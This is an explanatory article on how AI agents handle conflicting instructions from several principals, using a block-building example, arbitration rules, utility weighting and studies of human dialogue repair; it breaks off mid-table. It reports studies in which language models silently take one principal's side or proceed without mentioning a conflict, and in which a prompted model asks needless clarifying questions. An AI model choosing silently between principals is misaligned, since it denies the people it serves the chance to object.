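# Conflicting instructions from several principals: whether cooperative AI agents resolve them, and how resolution is detected in dialogue

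## What conflicting instructions are and what it takes to resolve them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as editing files, scheduling meetings or negotiating bills. Many agents take instructions from more than one person. A scheduling assistant works for a whole team, and a company's chatbot follows both the company's rules and its customers' requests. Sooner or later, two people will give instructions that the agent cannot both follow. What it should do then depends on why the instructions conflict, which their wording often doesn't reveal.

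Someone with a claim on an agent's obedience is usually called a *principal*. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, defines a principal as whoever an agent works for and has to answer to, which can be a person, a team, an organisation or an automated system with delegated authority. In a looser sense, a principal is anyone whose instructions the agent should act on, whether or not the agent acts for that person's benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

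A person can talk to an agent without being its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes an agent that handles phone disputes for a customer. The company's representative can press, flatter or hurry the agent, but the customer is its only principal. If the representative's wishes clash with the customer's instructions, the agent faces outside pressure rather than a conflict between principals.

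The economist Radner (2018) defines a *team* as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. A team works under *partial information* when each member knows or sees only part of what the task requires, and this alone can lead members to give contradictory orders.

### One block, two orders

The following example is invented, but its geometry comes from *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), an experiment in which language models construct a block building together. The board is a three-by-three grid. A small block fills one cell, and a large block, called a domino, fills two neighbouring cells. Each director has a picture of one wall of the finished building. A builder, who has no picture, moves the blocks.

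Suppose Ana's picture shows the left wall and Ben's shows the far wall. The target has a red domino in the corner where these walls meet, lying along the far wall. Ben sees the domino's long side, which takes up two cells of his picture, while Ana sees only its end, which takes up one. So Ana tells the builder to put a small red block in the corner, and Ben tells the builder to put a large one there.

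The builder cannot obey both orders as worded, but each director has described a picture accurately, and a single building matches both pictures. This is an *apparent conflict*, in which instructions seem incompatible only because the people giving them see different parts of the same situation. The remedy is to share information about how the pictures relate. More detail about Ana's red square would not help the builder, but once she adds that she is looking from the left, the builder can work out that a domino pointing away from her would look small. Establishing a director's viewpoint can take effort. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) ran the task with groups of four people, and the directors did not know which side of the building their own picture showed.

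If instead the corner cell appears in both pictures, and Ana calls its block red while Ben calls it orange, no difference of viewpoint can reconcile their reports, so at least one director is wrong. This is a *conflict of belief*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* (2011), the American philosopher held that people disagree in belief only if their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants or needs to bring the beliefs into line. Spouses who remember different wedding dates disagree in this sense only if one of them cares, perhaps because they would like to celebrate on the day. Ana and Ben need to agree, because the builder can put only one block in the corner.

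The directors can settle a disagreement about the block's colour by weighing evidence. They can look again, or ask whose screen has a glare and who has misread colours before. Counting any other witnesses can also help, but the count is only evidence of the block's colour and doesn't give anyone the right to decide it.

An apparent conflict can easily become a conflict of belief. If Ana goes from "it looks small from here" to "it is small", she now holds a false belief. One fact about viewpoints is enough to correct it, but a misread colour can persist however much anyone explains about who sits where.

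### When the directors want different buildings

In a version of this example without the target, Ana wants a narrow tower, Ben wants a long low wall, and there is room for only one of them. Ana and Ben give the builder the same instructions as before, in the same words. Ana asks for a small red block in the corner, which would be the foot of her tower, and Ben asks for a large red block there, which would be the start of his wall.

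In a *conflict of goals*, the instructions stay incompatible even when everyone knows everything, because the principals want different outcomes. If the directors tell each other their plans, Ana learns about Ben's wall and Ben learns about the tower, but their orders are still incompatible. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. Two researchers may agree about which disease each of two treatments would cure, and still disagree about which treatment to fund when there is only enough money for one.

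Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, described a school of thought that attributes conflict to people's misunderstanding of each other's true positions and prescribes better communication. That works in the domino case, but Pondy warned that if the true positions are opposed, more open communication may only make the conflict worse.

Talking can still help when goals conflict. Ana and Ben might find a design with a tower at one end of a wall that both could accept, or one of them might come to want something different. Stevenson thought that new beliefs often change attitudes, as when employees turn against a chief executive after learning what she earns. But such a change isn't guaranteed, and he concluded that reasoning may be unable to settle some ethical disputes.

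If discussion doesn't resolve the conflict, the builder needs an *arbitration rule*, a stated rule for choosing between conflicting instructions. The rule might be to follow the senior director, to follow the majority, or to refer the question to a named person. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a rule based on rank. Instructions to its models can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and a "Chain of Command" assigns each instruction a level of authority that determines which should apply.

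Someone has to choose the rule for resolving a conflict, and that choice favours some principals over others. If Ana is senior, a seniority rule gives her the tower she wants, while a coin toss gives Ben an even chance of getting his wall. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, therefore treats resolving such conflicts as partly a normative question about whose interests take precedence, which engineering alone cannot answer. Existing law offers limited help. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Schwarcz, who wrote in 2010 that agency law deals more with an agent's duty to a given principal than with conflicts among principals. Asking every principal for consent is not a general solution either. The same paper calls it highly impractical, if not impossible, to get informed consent from all the principals of a popular AI system, who may number in the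 millions.

Because the builder hears the same words in each case, the builder has to work out what kind of conflict it is before trying to resolve it. If the builder settles the domino case by seniority, Ana's order will prevail and the small block will spoil a building that both directors wanted. Repeatedly asking for more detail about the tower and the wall will waste everyone's time. A sensible first step is to ask what each director can see and what each is trying to achieve, because the answers differ between cases even when the orders are the same. Real disputes are often mixed, which makes them harder to diagnose. In Stevenson's example of a wage dispute, the union and the company want different wages, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. Evidence can settle the disagreement about prices without settling the one about wages.

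### One agent for several principals, or several agents together

Agents receive conflicting instructions in two arrangements. In the first, a single agent serves several principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by a level of authority, a private context that the others may not see, and a utility function, which measures how well an outcome serves that user. The agent looks for the action with the highest weighted sum of utilities, within limits set by an explicit policy. The weights come from outside the model, and without them the agent cannot use the sum to determine whose loss counts for more.

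Yang and colleagues argue that today's language models are poorly prepared for this role because developers train them on conversations with one user. The chat formats they tested have a single slot for "the user", so messages from several people all go into that slot, labelled by name. They suspect that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often.

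In the other arrangement, several agents must act together. Qian and colleagues describe a case in which one engineer, Alice, has a coding agent fixing a security bug in two files while another engineer, Bob, has an agent reorganising those files and a third one to remove duplicated code. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The agents may produce edits that will not merge, or one may overwrite the other's work without anyone noticing. Qian and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be merged code that looks plausible but is inconsistent. When all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can always step in and decide. Otherwise, the conflict has to be settled by agreement between the principals, by a policy they accepted in advance, or by an arbiter they both recognise.

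Separate principals can have compatible goals. Alice wants secure code and Bob wants tidy code, and a repository can be both. Their clash is more like the domino example than the example of the tower and the wall, and announcing plans beforehand might have prevented it.

The block-building task has features of both arrangements. To the builder, it looks like one agent taking orders from several people. As a whole, it is a team in Radner's sense, with a shared goal and divided information. Directors who share a goal are therefore principals only in a weak sense. The builder should act on what Ana says, but not for her sake, and she loses nothing if the builder ignores her order and the building comes out right. Yang and colleagues do not count users who only supply information as independent principals. Under Qian and colleagues' definition, the only principal in a block-building team is arguably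 whoever set the target.

So results about such teams do not carry over directly to people with opposed interests. Ana and Ben have no reason to mislead the builder while they share a target. Once they want different buildings, Ben might gain by exaggerating what his wall requires, and the exchange of information that resolved the apparent conflict becomes less trustworthy. A model that fails with the blocks, on the other hand, might still apply a rule of rank without trouble, because obeying the senior of two people can take far less reasoning than fitting three pictures into one building.

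### Noticing, saying so, settling, and settling correctly

A conflict is resolved, in the broad sense, when it no longer blocks or distorts action. Studies often use that one word for four separate achievements. The builder may notice that the orders clash, tell the directors, settle the matter so that work goes on, and settle it correctly. These can occur in almost any combination. For example, a builder who missed Ana's order and laid the domino for Ben would settle the conflict correctly without having noticed it.

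*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) compared how often language models acknowledge a conflict when asked about it with how often they mention it during ordinary tasks. Five small and mid-size models received prompts that assigned two opposed roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller, and no rule for choosing between them. When the models were asked directly whether they could satisfy both roles, 72% of answers acknowledged a conflict. On ordinary tasks, only 22% of answers declared the roles incompatible, another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% contained no acknowledgement. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of others, assigned these labels. Because the direct question points to the conflict, the 72% measures what models can recognise when prompted, and doesn't establish that they had noticed the conflict during the tasks without mentioning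 it.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with contradictions inside one user's request, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. GPT-4o did well when asked whether a request contained a conflict, but when it had to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, it went ahead without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user more often than any other model tested, in 45% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Each request had a single author, so the result shows that models can stay silent about a conflict even when they don't have to choose between principals.

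In the task of Zhu and colleagues, a group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure fits their pictures, but it succeeds only if the structure matches the target. The tower and the wall have no target, so a resolution there is correct if the builder followed the arbitration rule in force. Where there is no rule, as in the prompts of Lee and colleagues, a researcher can record which side an answer favours but cannot mark it right or wrong. The models in their study took one side outright in 45% of answers, and 35% of the answers that looked like compromises still leaned towards one of the roles.

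In the example with Ana and Ben, the possible outcomes look like this.

| Outcome | Shared target (the domino) | Different buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct settlement | The builder lays the domino along the far wall, and both pictures match. | The builder follows the rule in force. |
| Wrong settlement | Everyone accepts a small block, and the far wall no longer matches Ben's picture. | The builder misapplies the rule and obeys the wrong director. |
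| Silent choice | The builder picks a size and never mentions the clash. | The builder starts the tower, and Ben finds out when he sees it. |
| Request for clarification | The builder asks which wall each director can see. | The builder asks who has the final say. |
| Deadlock | The directors repeat their orders, and the corner stays empty. | Neither director gives way, and no rule applies. |

The rows overlap. A silent choice can be right or wrong, but it has its own row because the directors lose the chance to object. Asking for clarification delays the resolution. The delay is often worthwhile, but an agent can ask too often. He and colleagues added a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. On requests with one conflict, the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o asked from 1% to 96%. GPT-4o also asked needless questions about 40% of the requests that contained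 no conflict.

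## Formal models of resolving a disagreement

An agent must choose which conflicts to ask about, since asking about every possible one wastes its principals' time and never asking may lead it to act on a mistake. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1995) sets out a procedure for deciding which disagreements to raise and what to say about them. The procedure is meant for a computer system that helps a user make a plan, and it covers only conflicts of belief. Chu-Carroll and Carberry assume that both parties want the plan that serves them best as a group, and that neither insists on winning the argument, misleads the other, or holds back information for later use.

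### Arguing only about what affects the plan

Chu-Carroll and Carberry describe a Propose-Evaluate-Modify cycle. One party proposes actions and beliefs for the shared plan. The other evaluates the proposal and, if it is unacceptable, proposes a modification. The first party then evaluates the modification and may propose a change to it, so negotiations can be nested. Earlier researchers had found that disagreements in library enquiries never went beyond the first conflict and its immediate resolution. Transcripts of other consultations contained longer arguments, which the nested cycle is meant to handle.

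In their worked example, the system says it thinks Dr Smith is teaching a course on AI next semester. The user replies that Dr Smith isn't teaching it and is going on sabbatical next year. The system represents this reply as a small tree. The claim about teaching is at the top because it affects the plan. The claim about the sabbatical is below it as evidence, and the two are linked by the premise that people on sabbatical don't teach.

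The system evaluates the tree from the bottom up, since accepting or rejecting evidence may change whether it accepts the conclusion. For each claim, it collects the evidence on both sides, including any of the user's evidence that it has already accepted. Each piece of evidence consists of a belief and its link to the claim, and is only as strong as the weaker of the two. Beliefs are graded as warranted, strong or weak, depending partly on the speaker's expertise and how firmly the speaker stated them. If one side clearly outweighs the other, the system accepts or rejects the claim. Otherwise, it exchanges information with the user and evaluates the claim again, and may accept the user's view without negotiating.

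The system has two pieces of evidence against the claim that Dr Smith will be on sabbatical. The better one is a warranted belief that he has postponed his sabbatical until 1997. The other is a strong belief that he won't be visiting IBM next year, which would matter if he had said he wanted to spend his sabbatical only there. So the system rejects the claim, although it accepts that a sabbatical would rule out teaching. It also rejects the user's top-level claim, because it already believed the opposite and has rejected the user's only evidence.

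A conflict warrants resolution only if it concerns a claim at the top of a tree, because two parties who agree on what to do don't need to agree on why. If the system had agreed for some other reason that Dr Smith wasn't teaching, it would have left the mistake about the sabbatical uncorrected.

Next, the system decides which belief to address by looking for rejected claims that might change the user's mind about the top claim if the user gave them up. It first checks whether refuting the user's evidence would be enough, then whether to attack the conclusion directly, and then whether to do both. Evidence comes first because it is usually better to continue with the topic someone has just introduced than to go back to an earlier one. Here, refuting the claim about the sabbatical should be enough.

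Finally, the system chooses which evidence to give. The user stated the sabbatical as plain fact, so the system predicts that a bare denial won't be convincing, but that either of its two pieces of evidence would be. It prefers the evidence it is most confident in, then evidence that is new to the user, then the shortest chain of reasons. It is more confident in the postponement, so it replies that Dr Smith is not going on sabbatical next year because he has put it off until 1997.

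In this model, the system may not alter the user's proposal until both parties believe that the rejected claim is unacceptable, so neither party can silently override the other. If the user isn't convinced, they can make a counter-proposal, and the cycle starts again.

Separating claims from links suits the domino example well. Ana says the red block is small because it fills one cell of her picture. The builder should accept that it fills one cell and reject the step from "one cell" to "small". Chu-Carroll and Carberry have a separate action for correcting a link, and a builder that used it would talk to Ana about viewpoints instead of disputing what she sees. But the builder would first need to know how the pictures relate. The procedure selects from evidence the system already has, and it can get more only through an exchange of information.

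The model also depends on predicting what the user believes and what would change the user's mind. Chu-Carroll and Carberry illustrated these predictions with the example above and reported no trial with users. They were unsure whether the system would ever reject a claim and then be unable to offer a convincing argument, since a collaborative agent should reject a claim only on strong evidence. But this could easily happen between two well-informed people who each find the other's evidence weak.

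### Revealing no more than the conflict requires

That model treats withholding information as a failure of cooperation, but agents with different owners may have good reasons to withhold it. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) presents a procedure in which two autonomous vehicles reveal information a little at a time and stop as soon as the conflict disappears.

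Their running example has two cars on a two-lane highway. An obstacle is ahead of the front car in its lane, and the rear car is approaching from behind in the left lane. Each car has a ranked list of goals, such as avoiding a collision, changing lane and driving fast. A strategy specifies what a car does at each moment, given what the car believes has happened so far. A *winning strategy* achieves the car's goals in every situation consistent with its evidence. With complete information, the cars are in conflict if each could achieve all its goals with the other's help but they cannot both achieve all their goals. With partial information, the front car may also believe that it faces a conflict simply because it can't rule out enough possibilities.

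The procedure has four steps, and each costs more privacy or freedom than the one before.

1. The cars share observations. The front car would rather pull out behind the rear car if the rear car is fast, and ahead of it if it is slow. Its radar indicates a fast car and its laser sensor a slow one, so neither move is right in both cases. The rear car reports that it is fast, and the front car trusts this report over its own sensors. Pulling out behind is now a winning strategy, and the rear car has revealed only its speed.

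2. They share parts of their strategies. Now suppose the front car knows that the rear car is fast, but the rear car is far enough away to brake hard. The front car asks whether it plans to slow down, and it answers that it does not. The rear car has now disclosed something about its future behaviour, and the front car will rely on it.

3. They share goals. If the rear car keeps its plans to itself, the front car can reveal its own goals and ask the rear car to respect them. The rear car agrees, and so gives up the option of braking.

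4. They negotiate which goals to sacrifice. The front car wants to change lane at once, and the rear car wants to keep its speed. A function assigns a value to each combination of goals, and the cars adopt the most valuable combination that they can achieve together. In the example, safety comes first and the rear car's speed comes second because it is in the fast lane, so the front car has to wait. To get this far, the cars must reveal enough about their priorities for someone to compare them.

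The "justifications" in the title are labels that record where each piece of information came from, such as the radar or the other car. The program keeps contradictory readings in separate, internally consistent sets, so it doesn't have to decide immediately which sensor is right. It lists the strategies that would work for the front car if the rear car helped, then tests whether they would still work given what the rear car might do to pursue its own goals. If none would, the program traces which labelled facts caused each failure, looks for information at the current step that would remove the cause, and tries again. If that fails, it moves to the next step.

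This order of steps could also help an agent identify the kind of conflict it is in. A conflict that disappears once the parties share observations was only apparent, while one that reaches the fourth step is a conflict of goals. The builder could do the same by asking Ana and Ben what they see, then what they plan, then what they want. Resolution at the third step is harder to interpret, because the rear car may have given up something it cared about.

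Damm and colleagues tested their program only on a toy version of the highway, in which two cars hop from position to position. They assumed that nothing the cars perceive changes while the program runs, and that new information only rules out possibilities. They also ignored deadlocks in which each car waits for the other to answer. Even under these assumptions, the program can finish without a resolution, and the cars then need an outside arbiter. The function that ranks the goals must also be supplied from outside, and Damm and colleagues say it would have to reflect ethics and law.

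Another weakness is that the front car accepts whatever the rear car reports. A slow rear car could report that it is fast, and the front car would wait for it to pass.

### Weighing one principal against another

The fourth step needs some way to compare what different parties want. For a single agent with N principals, the weighted sum of utilities that Yang and colleagues propose can be written as follows:

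$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent should choose, $U_i(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ to principal $i$, and $w_i$ is that principal's weight. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that an explicit policy permits. The policy can impose precedence, so that the agent may not favor a junior principal's request over a conflicting one from a senior principal. It can also restrict access, so that the agent reveals private information only to people with permission to see it.

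Suppose Ana and Ben want different buildings, and the builder has three options. Option A is Ana's tower, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to Ben. Option B is Ben's wall, worth 1 to him and nothing to her. Option C, a short wall with a low tower at one end, is worth 0.6 to each of them.

| Rule | A (tower) | B (wall) | C (both, smaller) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
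| 0.8 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| Strict precedence for Ana (her utilities only) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | A |

Option C scores 0.6 whenever the weights add up to one, so Ana gets her tower only if her weight is above 0.6. Strict precedence also gives her the tower, but it differs from giving her a large weight. If the tower were worth only 0.61 to Ana, weights of 0.8 for her and 0.2 for Ben would give it a score of 0.488, and the builder would choose C. Under strict precedence, the builder would still choose the tower, because 0.61 is more than 0.6 and Ben's loss doesn't count.

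Access rules can also change the result. Suppose the builder couldn't carry out option C without telling Ana something Ben said in confidence. The policy would then rule out C. With equal weights, A and B would tie at 0.5, and the formula wouldn't determine which to build.

The formula also assumes that 0.6 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben are the same amount of satisfaction, but nobody can tell this from their instructions. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by fixing the utilities and weights in advance, so their scores measure how well models comply with a stated policy. They leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

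In practice, an agent would often have to ask people what they want, and people can misstate it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) deals with an agent in this position. Yang and colleagues cite it as a formal treatment of principals with different utilities. The example with Ana and Ben shows how the incentive to exaggerate arises.

If Ana's ratings have a weight of 0.55 and Ben's 0.45, and both rate the options honestly from 0 to 1, C wins with 0.6 against 0.55 for the tower. But if Ana says that C is worth only 0.4 to her, its score drops to 0.49 and the tower wins. Ben could respond by overrating C, but Ana can still make the tower win by rating it 1 and everything else 0. The tower then scores at least 0.55, and no other option can score more than 0.45. So a weight just over half gives Ana complete control if nobody can check whether her ratings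 are honest.

If the weights were exactly equal and Ben were honest, the same lie would only produce a tie between the tower and the wall. A coin toss would then give Ana 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 she gets by telling the truth. Strict precedence removes her reason to lie, since she gets her favourite option anyway, but it ignores Ben.

### Several speakers and one listener

Nath and colleagues ask a different question in CRAFT, where the directors share a target. Their formal model describes what each director should say so that the builder learns what it needs to know. It extends a model of a single speaker that Nguyen published in 2024:

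$$S_{\text{bps}}(u \mid z^*, c) \propto S_{\text{base}}(u \mid z^*, c) \cdot L(z^* \mid u, c)$$

Nguyen's bounded pragmatic speaker wants to convey a meaning $z^*$ in a context $c$. The model multiplies the probability that an ordinary speaker would produce the utterance $u$ by the probability that an imagined listener would recover $z^*$ from it. "Put it there" is easy to say, but the second probability is low if "there" could be any of nine cells.

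Each CRAFT director follows the same formula, with its own base speaker $S_i$ and its own imagined listener. Its meaning $z_i^*$ is the gap between its picture of the target and the current board. Its context $c_i$ contains its picture, the conversation so far and whatever the other directors have said in the current turn. Nath and colleagues then define a joint listener, who hears all three directors:

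$$L_{\text{joint}}(z^* \mid u_1, u_2, u_3, c) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lambda_i R_i(u_i, s, T)\Big)$$

The reward $R_i$ is the progress towards the target $T$, from the current board $s$, that is due to director $i$'s utterance, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. The best joint policy multiplies the three base speakers by this listener:

$$\pi^*(u_1, u_2, u_3 \mid z^*, c) \propto \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{3} S_i(u_i \mid z_i^*, c_i)\Big) \cdot L_{\text{joint}}(z^* \mid u_1, u_2, u_3, c)$$

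With only one director, this formula reduces to Nguyen's. Nath and colleagues conclude from it that each director should supply exactly what the builder needs and the others have not yet said, and that a group can therefore fail even if every member speaks well. This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, though it is plausible and their experiment gives some evidence for it.

The problem is that each reward depends on only one director's words. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the policy splits into three separate parts:

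$$\pi^* \propto \prod_{i=1}^{3} \Big[ S_i(u_i \mid z_i^*, c_i) \cdot \exp\big(\lambda_i R_i(u_i, s, T)\big) \Big]$$

Nath and colleagues derive this line in their appendix and take it to confirm that their model keeps the form of Nguyen's. But the line also means that the joint listener splits into three separate listeners. If the base speakers are independent, as the proof assumes, the best thing for Ana to say doesn't depend on what Ben says.

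Adding a value for Ana's message to a value for Ben's cannot express redundancy. Suppose the builder needs two facts, each worth one unit of progress, and Ana and Ben can each state one of them. The builder gains two units if they state different facts and one unit if they state the same fact. Of the four possible pairs of messages, two match and two differ. If each pair's value is a sum, the two matching pairs must have the same total value as the two differing pairs, because both totals contain the same four terms. The true totals are 2 and 4, so no choice of rewards or weights can reproduce them.

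Contradiction also fails this test, because the value of one director's message depends on the other's, and the sum has no term for that dependence. If both directors, Ana and Ben, name the colour of the same corner, the builder can act when they agree but is stuck when they don't.

The proof treats the base speakers as independent given the conversation history and the board, so a director can't use what the others have just said to avoid repeating it, even though each director's context includes it. The contexts are also circular if taken literally, since each director would be responding to the other two at the same moment. Speaking in turn, as the directors do in the experiment, would solve that. Ben could then adapt to Ana, but only if his base speaker happened to do so, because the listener still wouldn't provide the intended reward for adapting.

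A better defence is to restore the normalising constant, which the derivation leaves out of the factorised formula. The joint listener is a probability distribution over possible meanings, so its probabilities must add up to one, and the constant that ensures this depends on all three messages together.

Suppose that the corner and the middle of a wall can each be red or blue, so there are four equally likely targets. If Ana and Ben both truthfully say that the corner is red, two targets remain, each with probability one half. If Ana truthfully describes the corner and Ben the middle, only the correct target remains. A listener with properly normalised probabilities prefers the second pair of messages, but the factorised formula gives both pairs the same score. So separate rewards can work inside a listener that recognises redundancy, but then the joint policy no longer splits into three,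 and the last step in the appendix fails. The rewards would also have to be defined for every target the builder might have in mind, not just the true one.

Letting each reward depend on all three messages would be simpler. Nath and colleagues already say in words that a director should maximise its marginal contribution, which depends on what the others said.

A corrected model shouldn't treat all repetition as waste, though. Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, analysed 55 conversations from a radio programme on financial advice. About 12% of the utterances were redundant, meaning their content had already been stated or followed from something already said. In one conversation, the host told a caller that she could move some money "without penalty", and the caller repeated the phrase. Walker argues that this showed she had heard and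 accepted the answer. Other redundant remarks remind the listener of a relevant fact, or spell out a conclusion that the listener might not reach in time. A rule against redundancy only makes sense if listeners remember everything, draw every inference and accept whatever they hear.

The same applies to the blocks. If Ben repeats Ana's report that the corner is red, the builder learns that the two pictures agree, but nothing new about the corner. Ben's repetition is useful if one of the directors might have misread a colour, but only because Ana spoke first.

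## How human teams settle conflicting instructions

When people give conflicting instructions, they often have to clear up a misunderstanding before they can tell whether they disagree. Linguists use the word *repair* for the turns in which speakers notice and fix a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes pointing out a problem from fixing it. The speaker or a listener can do either, so a listener may point out a problem that the speaker then fixes.

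### Who points out a problem and who fixes it

In the recorded conversations that Schegloff and colleagues studied, speakers mostly corrected themselves, usually before their turn was over. When listeners stepped in, they tended to show where the problem was and leave the correction to the speaker, even if they clearly knew the answer. When one speaker called a waitress a "waider", the listener asked "Wait-er?", and the speaker replied "Waitress, sorry". Listeners also waited until the speaker had finished, and often a moment longer, giving the speaker another chance to notice the mistake.

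Listeners rarely made the correction themselves. Those who did often phrased it as a guess ("Y'mean narrow?"), and speakers often took a correction as disagreement. Schegloff and colleagues explain this by arguing that anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it could also carry on with the conversation, so stopping to correct it suggests that something else is wrong. They noticed that adults seem to correct children more freely, and thought this might extend to anyone still learning a skill. They gave no counts for these patterns.

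A builder's question can therefore be ambiguous. Suppose Ana asks for a small block after Ben has asked for a large one, and the builder says "Small?" Ana may think the builder didn't hear her, or she may take the question as a hint that she is wrong. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly use such questions to lead up to a disagreement.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal talk among family and friends in 12 languages. Listeners pointed out a communication problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, they used the same three main kinds of question. A question like "Huh?" doesn't specify the problem, one like "Who?" asks about one part of the remark, and one like "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

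More specific questions take more effort from the listener, but people generally asked the most specific one they could. The estimated chance of a "Huh?" was 39% in undisturbed conditions and 78% when noise interfered. If the first question didn't clear up the problem, the next was usually more specific. A builder who followed this practice would ask Ana "Do you mean it looks small from the left?", which she could answer in one word.

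Family conversations seldom involve instructions as exact as which cell to put a block in. *The Distribution of Repair in Dialogue* (Colman and Healey, 2011) compared 30 everyday conversations with 128 recordings of the Map Task, in which one person describes a route and another draws it. Each has a map that the other can't see, and some landmarks appear on only one of the maps. There was a repair every five turns in everyday conversation and every 2.4 turns in the Map Task. These figures include speakers correcting themselves, so they aren't comparable with those of Dingemanse and colleagues.

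Repairs in the Map Task differed by role. The person drawing the route asked for clarification and offered corrections more often, while the person describing it restarted and rephrased more often. Every participant played both roles, so differences between individuals can't explain this. The ratio of corrections to clarification requests was also higher than in everyday talk. But Colman and Healey counted suggestions phrased as questions, such as "the very end of the map?", as corrections, so many of the corrections may have been tentative.

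Routes tended to be more accurate when the person describing them restarted more sentences. The numbers of clarification requests and corrections did not independently predict accuracy. Frequent repair therefore isn't a sign that a team is doing badly.

### Three directors and a builder at a table

The Map Task has only one person giving directions. In most earlier tasks for studying common ground, each step also had a clear solution, so participants had little to disagree about. Zhu, Jung and colleagues (2025) say in *Multimodal Common Ground Annotation for Partial Information Collaborative Problem Solving* that they designed the Distributed Partial Information Puzzle, the human version of the block-building task, to produce meaningful disagreements.

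The target is a three-by-three-by-three structure of large Lego blocks, with no gaps in its walls. Directors may say or ask anything, but they may not show anyone their picture or touch the blocks. Nobody has a picture of the fourth side, so more than one structure may fit the three pictures. Each group gets a new target.

Zhu and colleagues collected 33 recordings totaling nearly 20 hours, or about 36 minutes each. The sessions include a harder round with a larger base and curved blocks, but the published analysis covers only the simpler round, and only for ten of the groups. Nine of them took seven minutes on average, ranging from under three minutes to just over thirteen. The other, Group 7, took almost 54 minutes and still got the building wrong. Its members produced 1,399 utterances, and its builder placed, moved or removed blocks 182 times. The other groups averaged 190 utterances and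 33 block actions.

Three cameras and a tabletop microphone recorded each session. Software transcribed the speech, and people corrected the transcripts against the video. Annotators then listed every claim about how the blocks were arranged, such as a director's remark that a small blue block is next to a green one from her side. They also rebuilt the structure step by step in a 3D tool, and a program used their version to identify when the builder had placed, moved or removed a block. They noted gestures, including pointing and nodding, and what each one meant. Finally, they marked whether each participant accepted, doubted or rejected each claim at the time.

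Two people annotated each kind of material independently, and the table shows how well they agreed. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. F1 measures the overlap between two descriptions and does not correct for chance.

| Material | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made in speech | kappa | 0.97 |
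| Positions of blocks | kappa | 0.89 |
| What participants accepted, doubted or rejected | kappa | 0.81 |
| Gestures noted by either annotator | F1 | 0.50 |
| Gestures noted by both annotators | F1 | 0.85 |

The annotators usually agreed about what a gesture meant if both had noticed it, but often only one of them had. Missing a gesture matters because a nod may be the only sign that a director has accepted a block. The very high agreement on speech may be inflated. Zhu, Jung and colleagues describe a procedure in which a language model drafted the list of claims and a person corrected it. If both annotators started from the same draft, they would agree more than two people working from scratch.

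### Inferring what the team agrees on

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take each other to know and accept. Researchers can't observe it directly, so Zhu and colleagues inferred it using three rules that treat what people see, do and say as evidence of what they believe. They call these rules "Seeing is Believing", "Acting is Believing" and "Saying is Believing". When at least two people accept the same claim, a program adds it to their common ground. The program temporarily removes anyone who expresses doubt about the claim, and deletes the claim if someone rejects it outright.

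Suppose Ana asks for a small red block in the corner and the builder puts one there. The program would record a belief that the two share, although the builder may only be following an order and Ben may still want the large block. If Ben says he isn't sure, the belief stays in the common ground of the other two, but if he says "no", the program removes it. So common ground between two members doesn't mean the team has settled the conflict. The rules also don't check whether Ana and the builder each know that the other agrees, which common ground in the usual sense requires.

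Zhu and colleagues compared these rules with three language models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion, and GPT-5-mini, which they replaced with GPT-5 when it left out part of an answer. The models read the annotations, without taking part in the building, and tried to work out the state of the structure at the end of each turn. A turn is the stretch between two changes in the common ground. The models received only the builder's actions in one test, and speech and gestures as well in another. To get a structure from the rules, the program assumed that everything in the inferred common ground was true and worked out what the structure would then look like.

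The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted set of relations between blocks, $A$, and the actual set, $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If a model predicts four relations, the structure has six, and three of them match, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. The "average" score is the mean of the scores after each turn, so it measures how well a method follows changes as they happen. The "global" score compares the final prediction with the finished structure. These are the means for the nine groups other than Group 7:

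| Method | Evidence | Average | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Actions | 0.219 | 0.049 |
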